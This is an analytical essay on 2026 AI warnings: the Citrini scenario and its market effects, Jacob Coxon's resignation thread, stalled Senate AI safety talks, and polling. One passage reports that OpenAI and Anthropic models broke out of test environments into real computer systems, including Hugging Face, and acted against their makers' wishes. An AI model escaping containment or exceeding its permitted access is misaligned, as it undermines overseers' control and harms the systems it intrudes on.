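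The angriest reply to Shumer came from people who wanted more enthusiasm for AI. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accused him of contradicting himself by writing both that a few hundred researchers were shaping the future and that anyone could build an app. The two claims are compatible, since people can use a tool every day without any say in how its makers develop it. Chilson and Frazier had a better case against the opening, which was bound to frighten people. Shumer later said he hadn't meant to scare anyone.

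### Citrini's memo from 2028

James van Geelen founded Citrini Research in 2023, and it became the top finance newsletter on the publishing site Substack after he identified good investments in AI and weight-loss drugs early. On Sunday, February 22, he and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The main part, Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), is written as a memo dated June 30, 2028, after the damage is done. Its second sentence describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction".

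The trouble starts with software. By 2026, coding agents are good enough that a company can threaten to build its own version of a program it rents, so vendors have to cut their prices. ServiceNow, which charges for each user, also loses 15 percent of its licences when its customers lay off 15 percent of their staff. It responds by cutting its own staff and spending the savings on AI. Soon every company with a lot of office workers does the same.

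Citrini gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by $15 million. In the story, companies keep buying AI as the economy weakens because it saves them money, and those under pressure buy more.

Spending then weakens. A product manager on $180,000 loses her job and takes one driving for Uber for $45,000, and people like her push down wages for those already doing such work. The top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, so Citrini estimates that losing 2 percent of white-collar jobs would cut non-essential spending by 3 to 4 percent. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and lay off more people. Citrini called this a loop with "no natural brake", and used "Ghost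 GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but that households never get to spend.

The losses then reach lenders. Investment funds have lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers will keep renewing their subscriptions. In September 2027 Zendesk, a customer-service software company, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. Life insurers have put households' retirement savings into the same kind of debt, and markets crash that November. By June 2028, investors are worried about $13 trillion of mortgages, many owed by people with excellent credit records who no longer earn the salaries they borrowed against. Unemployment is 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak.

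### Citadel Securities' answer

Two days after the essay appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight. The rebuttal, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), objects to nearly every step of the essay's argument. Citadel Securities' owner, Ken Griffin, also founded Citadel, the hedge fund that later bought Aschenbrenner's shares.

| Citrini's scenario | Citadel Securities' objection |
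|---|---|
| AI replaces large numbers of office workers within about two years | New technologies spread slowly, then quickly, then level off. Daily use of AI at work was stable, and job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year |
| The loop has no natural brake | Automation raises demand for computing power and so its price. Where AI costs more than a worker, companies stop replacing workers |
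| Demand collapses while output grows | Total output has to match total spending, so investment, government spending or exports would have to rise |
| The gains go to owners of computing power and stop circulating | Owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but they still spend, invest and pay taxes |
| AI also does the new jobs that displaced workers might move into | Earlier technologies changed what people did at work without making workers obsolete |
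| The government is too slow and divided to help | Democracies facing mass unemployment would probably change their taxes and regulations |

The accounting objection is the strongest, but it doesn't defeat the whole scenario. Citrini describes output that is "still there" in 2028 and also a recession in which real output has been falling since early 2027. Those two claims conflict, but only the first, Ghost GDP, breaks the rules of accounting, because output and spending can fall together in a recession.

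*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a formal model published a month later, gives Citrini some support. In the model, a company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but loses only a small part of that worker's spending, because most of it would have gone to other companies. Each company therefore automates more than is good for companies collectively, even if it foresees the fall in demand. But the severity of the trap depends heavily on how much the owners spend, and the basic version assumes they spend nothing on what these companies sell, which is close to the assumption Flight had rejected.

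The long-run history Flight cites is also compatible with a few decades of hardship. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause", a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky suggested that this period is a better guide to AI than the gains that came later. It is a good precedent for stagnant wages, but it isn't evidence that a mortgage crisis is more likely.

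The weakest part of the rebuttal was the evidence that AI was spreading slowly. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of AI models, handled 21 trillion tokens of work by AI agents in February 2026 and 371 trillion in September. OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use, and some of the growth may have come from new customers switching to it. Still, such a large rise is hard to reconcile with the claim that the price of computing was already limiting companies' use of AI.

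Other critics made similar points in Claims Journal (2026). Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank complained about the essay's ratio of vibes to substance, but said this didn't mean it would turn out wrong. Ed Yardeni, who runs a research firm, went further and wrote that AI was "artificial but not intelligent", a dismissal that has held up much worse than Flight's.

### What moved shares on February 23

On the Monday after Citrini's essay, the S&P 500 fell 1 percent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7 percent, or 821 points. Investors also had news about tariffs. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on Friday, and on Saturday he announced a temporary 15 percent tariff on imports. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), the main Associated Press report, listed tariffs first and companies threatened by AI second among the causes, and did not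 mention Citrini. CNN's *Dow tumbles more than 800 points* (Towfighi) gave the same two causes.

The order of events that morning slightly favours AI over tariffs as the main cause of the fall. Sosnick (2026) wrote at midday in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* that the S&P 500 had opened roughly flat and briefly risen before fears about AI hit software and then financial companies. He reported that people were naming Citrini's essay as the immediate cause. If the tariffs had been enough to cause the fall, the market should have opened lower. But the essay had also been public since Sunday, so the timing isn't conclusive, although a 7,000-word post takes longer to spread than a presidential announcement.

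The share prices of individual companies are better evidence of the essay's effect. DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone, all of which Citrini had named, each fell more than 8 percent, according to TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*. A tariff on imports does little to explain why investors would sell shares in both a food-delivery app and a lender to software companies on the same day.

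Some other well-known stocks fell that day for different reasons. Small's *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (2026) attributed the declines in IBM, down 13 percent, and the security company CrowdStrike to the essay, but Citrini had mentioned neither company. IBM fell after Anthropic described new programming abilities for its Claude Code tool, according to Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk*. CrowdStrike's shares had been falling since Anthropic released a tool that finds security flaws in software.

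Investors had also been selling software shares for weeks. Shumer's essay mentions that software companies lost $1 trillion in value in a single week earlier that month. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 1.6 percent on February 12, ten days before Citrini published, as investors sold shares of companies that AI seemed likely to hurt. That was a bigger drop than on February 23. Shumer's essay was spreading on X at the time, but only the timing connects it to the fall. AppLovin, an advertising software company, had lost about 38 percent of its value in 2026 before it dropped another 9 percent on the day of the sell-off that people blamed on Citrini.

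The reports that Citrini's essay influenced the market are believable. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". Citrini's essay probably had a large effect on the payment, delivery and private-lending companies it named, and a small one on the market as a whole. Nobody has measured the effect precisely. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a study of how news about AI agents moves share prices, did not count February 23 separately because its effects overlapped with those of the next day.

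The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, rose 1.1 percent on Tuesday, helped by Anthropic's plans to partner with existing businesses. By then, people who had never heard of Citrini's newsletter had seen its figures in reports of the fall, which is how an availability cascade grows.

### The response in Washington

The clearest official response came from Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, who called Citrini's report "an interesting piece of science fiction" and told a reporter that it broke some of the basic accounting rules of economics. His remarks show that the report reached the White House, but they aren't evidence that it influenced policy, because he mentioned it only to dismiss it.

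Neither essay is known to have led to a bill or hearing, though members of Congress may well have mentioned them. The main proposals on AI and jobs were older. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. A month after Citrini's essay, Sanders introduced his bill to freeze data centre construction until there were policies to prevent job losses. Only the timing links his bill to the essays, and he had already called for such a moratorium in December 2025, before either essay appeared.

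Chilson and Frazier wrote that fear of AI was pressuring legislators to restrict it. Their account is very weak evidence of influence, because they named no legislator and were writing about fear in general as much as about Shumer. They also belonged to the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation of AI.

Neither essay gave legislators much to use. Shumer advised readers to pay for an AI subscription and build up savings. Citrini imagined Congress debating payments to displaced workers, funded partly by a tax on the computing power AI uses, but only as an example of politicians acting too late. The tax may deserve more attention. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a tax on profits does not slow automation because it doesn't change whether replacing a particular worker is profitable, but a tax on the AI's own work would change that.

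### The labour market by November

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, lower than the 4.28 percent Flight had quoted in February. Employers shed only 6,000 jobs in November, though hiring had stalled. Shumer had asked people to remember February 2020, but unemployment was nearly 15 percent by that April, so his comparison with Covid failed at least on speed. He had written that disruption would take time to ripple through the economy, which is a fair defence of his forecast but makes Covid an even stranger comparison.

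Low unemployment is a much weaker test of Citrini's scenario, in which the unemployment rate still looks unremarkable at the end of 2026 while employers stop hiring office workers. The scenario also includes a product manager who ends up driving for Uber, and the official rate would count that person as employed.

Citrini was wrong about layoffs, which in its story begin in early 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reported that the investment bank Goldman Sachs considered the wave delayed and expected companies to hire and fire few people for another year. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Only about 1,200 of the layoffs attributed to AI came in October, according to Wilkins (2026),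 in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

The count relies on what companies choose to say. Blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to overhiring, but a company that fears bad publicity may replace staff with AI without saying so. Goldman also estimated that data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*), though these are more use to electricians than to graphic designers. Flight had pointed to the start of the construction boom in February.

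The evidence on hiring is considerably worse. According to Borri and colleagues, Erik Brynjolfsson and two other researchers found in payroll records that jobs grew more slowly for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because companies hired fewer of them. AI may not explain the whole difference, since Lichtenberg suggested in February that companies also believed they had hired too many people.

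Borri and colleagues come closer to isolating AI's effect. They measured each company's exposure to AI agents by how strongly its share price moved in weeks when agent use jumped. They followed 34.8 million job postings. After Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, companies one standard deviation more exposed had 4.73 percent lower growth in postings over six months. The effect was concentrated in junior jobs, and advertised wages did not fall.

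Viral essays can move share prices by changing what investors believe. But for this test Borri and colleagues fixed each company's exposure in September 2025, five months before either essay, so Shumer and Citrini can't have distorted the measure. The decline appears in every month from October 2025. Flight claimed in February that the labour data showed little sign of disruption. He was right about the national totals, but exposed companies were already advertising fewer junior jobs.

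| Claim | Date set | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shumer: AI is in the February 2020 phase of something much bigger than Covid | None | Overstated, since nothing comparable happened to jobs in the following ten months |
| Shumer: the capability for massive disruption could be here | End of 2026 | Due within weeks. Strong for software, less clear for other office work |
| Amodei, quoted by Shumer: half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappear | One to five years | Not yet due |
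| Citrini: layoffs of office workers start a wave | Early 2026 | Did not happen |
| Citrini: employers hire far fewer office workers | Late 2026 | Partly borne out, mainly for junior jobs |
| Citrini: recession | Mid-2027 | Not yet due |
| Citrini: 10.2 percent unemployment and a 38 percent fall in shares | June 2028 | Not yet due |

Citrini said plainly that it was not predicting any of this, so calling the missing layoffs a failed forecast is unfair. But it overstated its case in claiming that the loop had no natural brake. Nobody had evidence for that in February 2026, and Flight listed several plausible brakes.

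To reach 10.2 percent by June 2028, the United States would need about ten million more unemployed people than it had in November 2026. Goldman's forecast has become gloomier, though not nearly that gloomy. In October its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could eventually displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Briggs found that companies have tended to save layoffs from automation for downturns, and he expects a recession to bring on the layoffs, rather than the other way around as in Citrini's story. If a recession starts in 2027 for some unrelated reason, unemployment could rise much as Citrini described, and many people will probably conclude that the essay was right.

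## The September 2026 resignation thread and the Senate

Senators had shown little visible interest in Shumer's and Citrini's essays, but they reacted within two days to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in a seven-post thread on X on September 8, 2026 that he was leaving the AI industry. By the following weekend, the first post had 169 million views by X's count. A bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety seemed to be making progress the week of the thread, but by the end of the month the senators writing it were stuck.

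### What Coxon wrote

Coxon worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", but for different reasons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

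According to Coxon, "the people building AI" sincerely thought that it might kill everyone before the decade ended. But Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was too weak to withstand the competitive pressure on the people doing it, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

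Coxon was more measured in an interview the next day. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. When he said that neither company was acting responsibly, he probably meant that joining the race was irresponsible in itself, since the two statements are otherwise hard to reconcile.

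Coxon's first post, whose view count became famous, contained no proposal. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), by a pseudonymous blogger, quotes a later post in the thread, where Coxon wrote that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Coxon also urged researchers at the laboratories to call for different conditions. Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at Fortune, was therefore a little unfair to complain that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question of what anyone should do. But the later posts were too vague for a legislator to turn into a bill.

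### What his colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. He added that the most senior employees tended to be the most worried. He wrote that the companies continued partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believed less responsible developers would otherwise build the technology first. He thought researchers could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour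 but could not reliably align them. To the extent there was a plan, he wrote, it was to make AI systems good enough at alignment research to align their successors. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

These replies are good evidence that some senior people at Anthropic believe what Coxon described. They don't confirm all of it, because Coxon wrote about the end of the decade (2030), while Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036. The phrase "the people building AI" is also too broad. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks a substantial group of employees at the leading laboratories share Coxon's views but isn't sure they are a majority.

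The replies also can't show that the belief is right. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10 percent chance that losing control of AI would lead to extinction or something similarly severe. Unlike Hubinger's estimate, the survey question set no deadline, so Hubinger is considerably more pessimistic than the similar numbers suggest. Both figures are personal estimates. Coxon's claim about insiders mainly overstated how many of them hold the belief, and the time by which the danger is predicted to occur has not yet arrived.

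### The earlier warnings

Other employees had left AI companies with much the same message. Jan Leike had helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, where Aschenbrenner also worked, and Mrinank Sharma had worked on safeguards at Anthropic. Both knew more about safety research than Coxon did, but far fewer people saw their posts.

| Warning | Date | Main message | Recorded reach |
|---|---|---|---|
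| Leike's resignation from OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views |
| Sharma's resignation from Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees | July 28, 2026 | Washington should help to build the tools for slowing AI | 1,134 signatories on the first day |
| Coxon's resignation from Anthropic | September 8, 2026 | The companies are "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million views overnight, 169 million by September 13 |

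The 28-fold difference in views between Coxon's post and Leike's is too large to be explained by how views are counted, even though view counts don't show how many people saw each post.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter in which AI company employees asked the US government for help, carried more authority than any resignation. Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a total of 1,324 signatories. By the first evening, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026).

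The employees wanted an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and can't prove to them that it has slowed, so the signatories wanted a neutral way to check that everyone was slowing at once. The 2023 pause letter left this coordination problem unsolved, and this time employees of the competing companies were asking for help with it.

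### Why this one spread

Paddo argues that Coxon's thread spread because people inside the companies confirmed it. Employers had mostly met earlier resignations with silence, and a statement from the head of alignment science that included a number made one man's opinion seem more like a disclosure. But *Pacing the Frontier* had the support of more than a thousand insiders, including a chief executive, and drew much less attention. The wording may explain the difference, since few people outside the industry will share a request for governance tools, whereas Hubinger wrote "kill all humans". The order of events is also uncertain. The thread reached more than 100 million views overnight, and Hubinger may have replied because it was already spreading.

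The summer's incidents better explain why so many people were ready to listen. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says the break-ins and OpenAI's advances in mathematics had since dried it out. By September Marks could point to cases of AI systems acting against their makers' wishes, which readers had to imagine when Leike and Sharma resigned. The incidents can't be the whole explanation, though, because the July letter also followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

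Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger over data centres. Opposition became a majority view in February and March 2026, around the time of Sharma's post. In the first three months of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new building. This helps explain why American politicians of both parties felt free to react to Coxon. It explains the views less well, since worry about an electricity bill is very different from worry about extinction. British politicians also reacted, though they don't answer to American voters. A former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" development.

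Chance probably decided which warning benefited from all this. Lichtenberg describes research on information cascades, in which people copy what many others have visibly done instead of weighing the evidence themselves. A cascade can start when an early post happens to cross a threshold of visibility, for reasons as mundane as the timing of an algorithm. An exclusive that Coxon had arranged in advance with the *Wall Street Journal* also helped him, as did an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", on Joe Rogan's very popular podcast the same day.

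Repost counts fit this account. Sharma's message had about 5,000 reposts and a million views, or one repost for every 200 views. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces Coxon's first post with 164,000 reposts and 169 million views, or roughly one for every 1,000. People who saw Coxon's post were therefore about a fifth as likely to repost it. This suggests that his reach owed more to X's recommendations and a few very large accounts than to an unusual urge to share the post. It doesn't prove that his message was less persuasive, because the ratio of reposts to views usually falls when a post travels beyond its author's followers.

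Nobody can know how people would have responded to Coxon's warning without the break-ins or the *Journal*. The most likely explanation is that the incidents made a huge response to some warning possible, and that luck and good publicity made Coxon's the one that got it.

### The bill, day by day

Three senators were writing the bill that people came to associate with the thread: Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat; and John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader.

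On September 9, the day after the thread, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company wanted Congress to pass national safety rules before it adjourned. "The AI policy window is open, for now," he wrote. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the three senators' talks and posted her concerns about them the same day.

On September 10 the news site Semafor published *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Gold's sources thought that the draft bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it the following week. Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell", posted that he was working on legislation about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft that the public had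 not seen.

The momentum lasted about a day. On September 11 Gold reported that the senators and their colleagues disagreed over how far to go, in Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Reuters described the draft that day, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises its terms:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning that they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.
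- The government could block the release of some models that it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- The federal law would override state laws on AI.

Each part gave someone a reason to object. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Cantwell opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, and she had a strong case, because such a standard could have overridden California's existing law, SB 53.

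On September 14, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The next day the Republican leaders sounded doubtful, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Thune said he would see whether the bill "gets any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a solution to reach a vote. Several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch.

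Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by September 16 the window for acting before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, still planned to ask the Senate to pass a much narrower bill without a vote. The bill would require AI companies to build a "kill switch" that they, not the government, would control. He thought a broader bill would be impossible before the election and probably after it too.

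On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that, without a bipartisan agreement, any markup (the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it) would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January.

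The White House and AI companies reached a voluntary accord the same day. Two weeks earlier, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that he and Trump were summoning the industry's leaders to a meeting, and that the companies could "self-police". The accord suited that position because it let the administration show some action without imposing a legal duty on the companies, and it also gave hesitant senators a reason to wait.

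Cantwell released her own principles on October 7, which included a federal role in testing models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She and 16 colleagues had also asked Trump to negotiate an agreement on AI guardrails with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. A month after the thread, the committee's senior Democrat was still setting out principles, while its chairman was waiting for an agreement. In early December the lame-duck session had only a few weeks left.

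Lehane was wrong about the policy window, at least in Kingdon's sense of the term. A viral thread can add attention, but the problem already had everyone's attention, and there were plenty of proposals. Besides Cruz's bill and Kennedy's, a bipartisan House bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Another would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a model. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI. But the political will was missing. The president was opposed, neither party had agreed on a plan, and the election was less than two months away.

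### How the thread got credit for the bill

The dates don't support a later summary's claim that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the Senate bill. Gold called the bill "in-the-works" less than two days after the thread, and companies had already read a draft. Cruz had cancelled a markup scheduled for before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Aides told Roll Call that the bill built on legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress, which ended in January 2025, at least twenty months before Coxon resigned.

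The mistake is easy to make because Gold's article opens with legislators "jolted awake" by the thread and then turns to the bill. Both statements can be true, but someone who combines them into one sentence will probably write that the thread led to the bill and leave out "in-the-works", the phrase that shows the bill came first. Anyone who relies on that summary can't tell that the phrase is missing.

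Sanders and Casar announced their ban on superintelligence on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned. Lichtenberg lists Sanders's work on a bill among the political responses within roughly 48 hours of the thread, which could likewise lead readers to think the thread prompted the ban.

The thread had some influence. Gold reported that it startled legislators, and Cruz's "scary as hell" remark shows that the warning reached the committee chairman who controlled the bill's timetable. It may have made the senators hurry, but there is no sign that it affected what they wrote. The reported draft contains nothing like the temporary ban Coxon had suggested, and its main terms belong to the older debate over duties of care and state laws, which California had already been through.

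### "Hoax", "conspiracy" and the unvested shares

Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". Speaker Johnson said in milder terms that the industry's talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated, and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Republicans were divided. Cruz had said he was frightened, and Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to lead in designing any rules.

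The charge that someone had orchestrated the warnings has a little truth in it. According to paddo, sceptics found that the *Journal*'s exclusive had appeared 18 minutes before the thread, and that three AI policy accounts had shared the thread within 15 minutes. The suspicion did not come only from the right. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026), a long-standing critic of the movement that warns about extinction, also sees what appears to be a "coordinated effort" behind the publicity.

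Planning a resignation with a newspaper is ordinary publicity. Lambert, who thinks the chance of extinction is too low to be worth discussing, calls it "opportunistic media coordination" and believes Coxon was sincere. Nobody involved seems to have known how far the thread would spread. A conspiracy would also have to include Hubinger and Marks, who confirmed the thread's most alarming parts while still working for a company that was preparing to sell shares. Lambert worried more that people who wanted no safety rules could later treat the whole subject as a mass delusion.

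The other charge, which critics had also made against the 2023 extinction statement, was that warnings of extinction are advertising. Coxon expected it and wrote in his thread that this was "not a marketing stunt". He had left Anthropic after four months, and employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he then told Axios.

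That answers the charge about his Anthropic shares, but he still held equity in OpenAI. In principle he could profit if the public came to see its models as world-changing, although accusing a company's staff of not taking the stakes seriously is unlikely to raise its share price. His answer also doesn't cover the colleagues who backed him. Their best defense is what they wrote, because few investors will pay more for a company when its head of alignment science says it has no plan for controlling its future products.

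Some critics instead attacked Coxon's lack of experience. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs a consultancy, was surprised that Coxon could reach such a firm conclusion "after six weeks on the job". By Coxon's own account, he had been at Anthropic for four months. The objection is still fair for his judgement of Anthropic, but it matters much less for OpenAI, where he had spent most of the three years.

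### What the companies did

Most of the caution that people might attribute to the thread came before it. According to MPR News, both companies paused some evaluations in the summer while they added monitoring and safeguards. Nolan describes a pause in training, partly in response to the July letter. Either way, the pauses began before Coxon resigned. In a post on September 6, two days before the thread, Pachocki favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. But on the day of the thread, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

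Amodei's was the clearest response to Coxon from a company leader. On September 12 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. In an interview the same weekend, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said, "We need to slow down." By paddo's account, however, the essay said that pacing did not mean halting model training or technical progress. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models and did not want a private company to make the decision. Amodei agreed about the danger but kept the decision at Anthropic and invited outside evaluators to observe.

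The CNN interview shows that Amodei had read and largely accepted the warning, but not that it changed Anthropic's plans. He had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and his essay reused its phrase and argument. The thread may have led him to publish the essay some weeks earlier, or to speak more bluntly on television.

The evidence that the thread influenced OpenAI is thinner. Lehane's appeal to Congress appeared the day after the thread, but he gave the company's own models and research as his reason. In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done badly in alignment tests. Those results are enough to explain the decision, so only its timing connects it to the resignation.

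### The November statement, the share sale and the lawsuit

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, which had recruited Amodei to sign its 2023 extinction statement, published another statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision that February to drop its promises to pause unilaterally. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

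Anthropic went public the next day in the largest initial public offering on record. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, and the price rose 17 percent on the first day, according to the Associated Press. The shares fell below $83 within a week but were about 45 percent above that price by December 4. If the statement frightened investors, the effect was too small or too brief to see in the share price. The statement also came very late, since investors buying that week had already had two months to read that the head of alignment science thought the technology had more than a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

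The lawsuit could matter more. On November 12, a group of non-profits, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

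A legislator who quotes a warning, as Sanders did in March, has to persuade a majority, while a plaintiff has to persuade only a judge and can use the defendant's own words as evidence. An executive who has said publicly that a product might kill everyone can't easily claim later that nobody could have foreseen the danger. But foreseeing a danger doesn't in itself break a law on business practices, and a judge may well decide that halting an entire technology is a job for Congress. The companies can also argue that they warned the public rather than deceiving customers.

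The suit does not show that the warnings influenced government, because private organisations are citing them and no court has accepted their argument. It does change the possible consequences of a warning for a company. In 2023 a chief executive could sign a sentence about extinction without committing the company to anything, but if this case gets to trial, the company's lawyers may have to explain what that executive meant.

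## Did the warnings change public opinion?

Coxon's thread spread very widely, but a view count doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Pollsters can measure that by asking the same question before and after a warning, but very few did.

Polls about AI measure four things that are easy to confuse: awareness, worry, support for rules, and salience. Awareness, which means thinking of AI without prompting as something that could end humanity, has risen a lot since 2022. Most Americans now say they are worried about AI when a pollster raises the subject, and want the government to regulate it more. But salience, AI's rank among people's priorities, was low in mid-2026, when very few voters ranked it among their main concerns. No poll ties any of these changes to a particular essay or letter.

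### Awareness

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that studies public awareness of AI's dangers, asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts respondents as aware of the risk from AI if they write AI, robots or computers, but not "technology". The question doesn't mention AI, so respondents have to think of it themselves. The share counted as aware rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in the summer of 2026.

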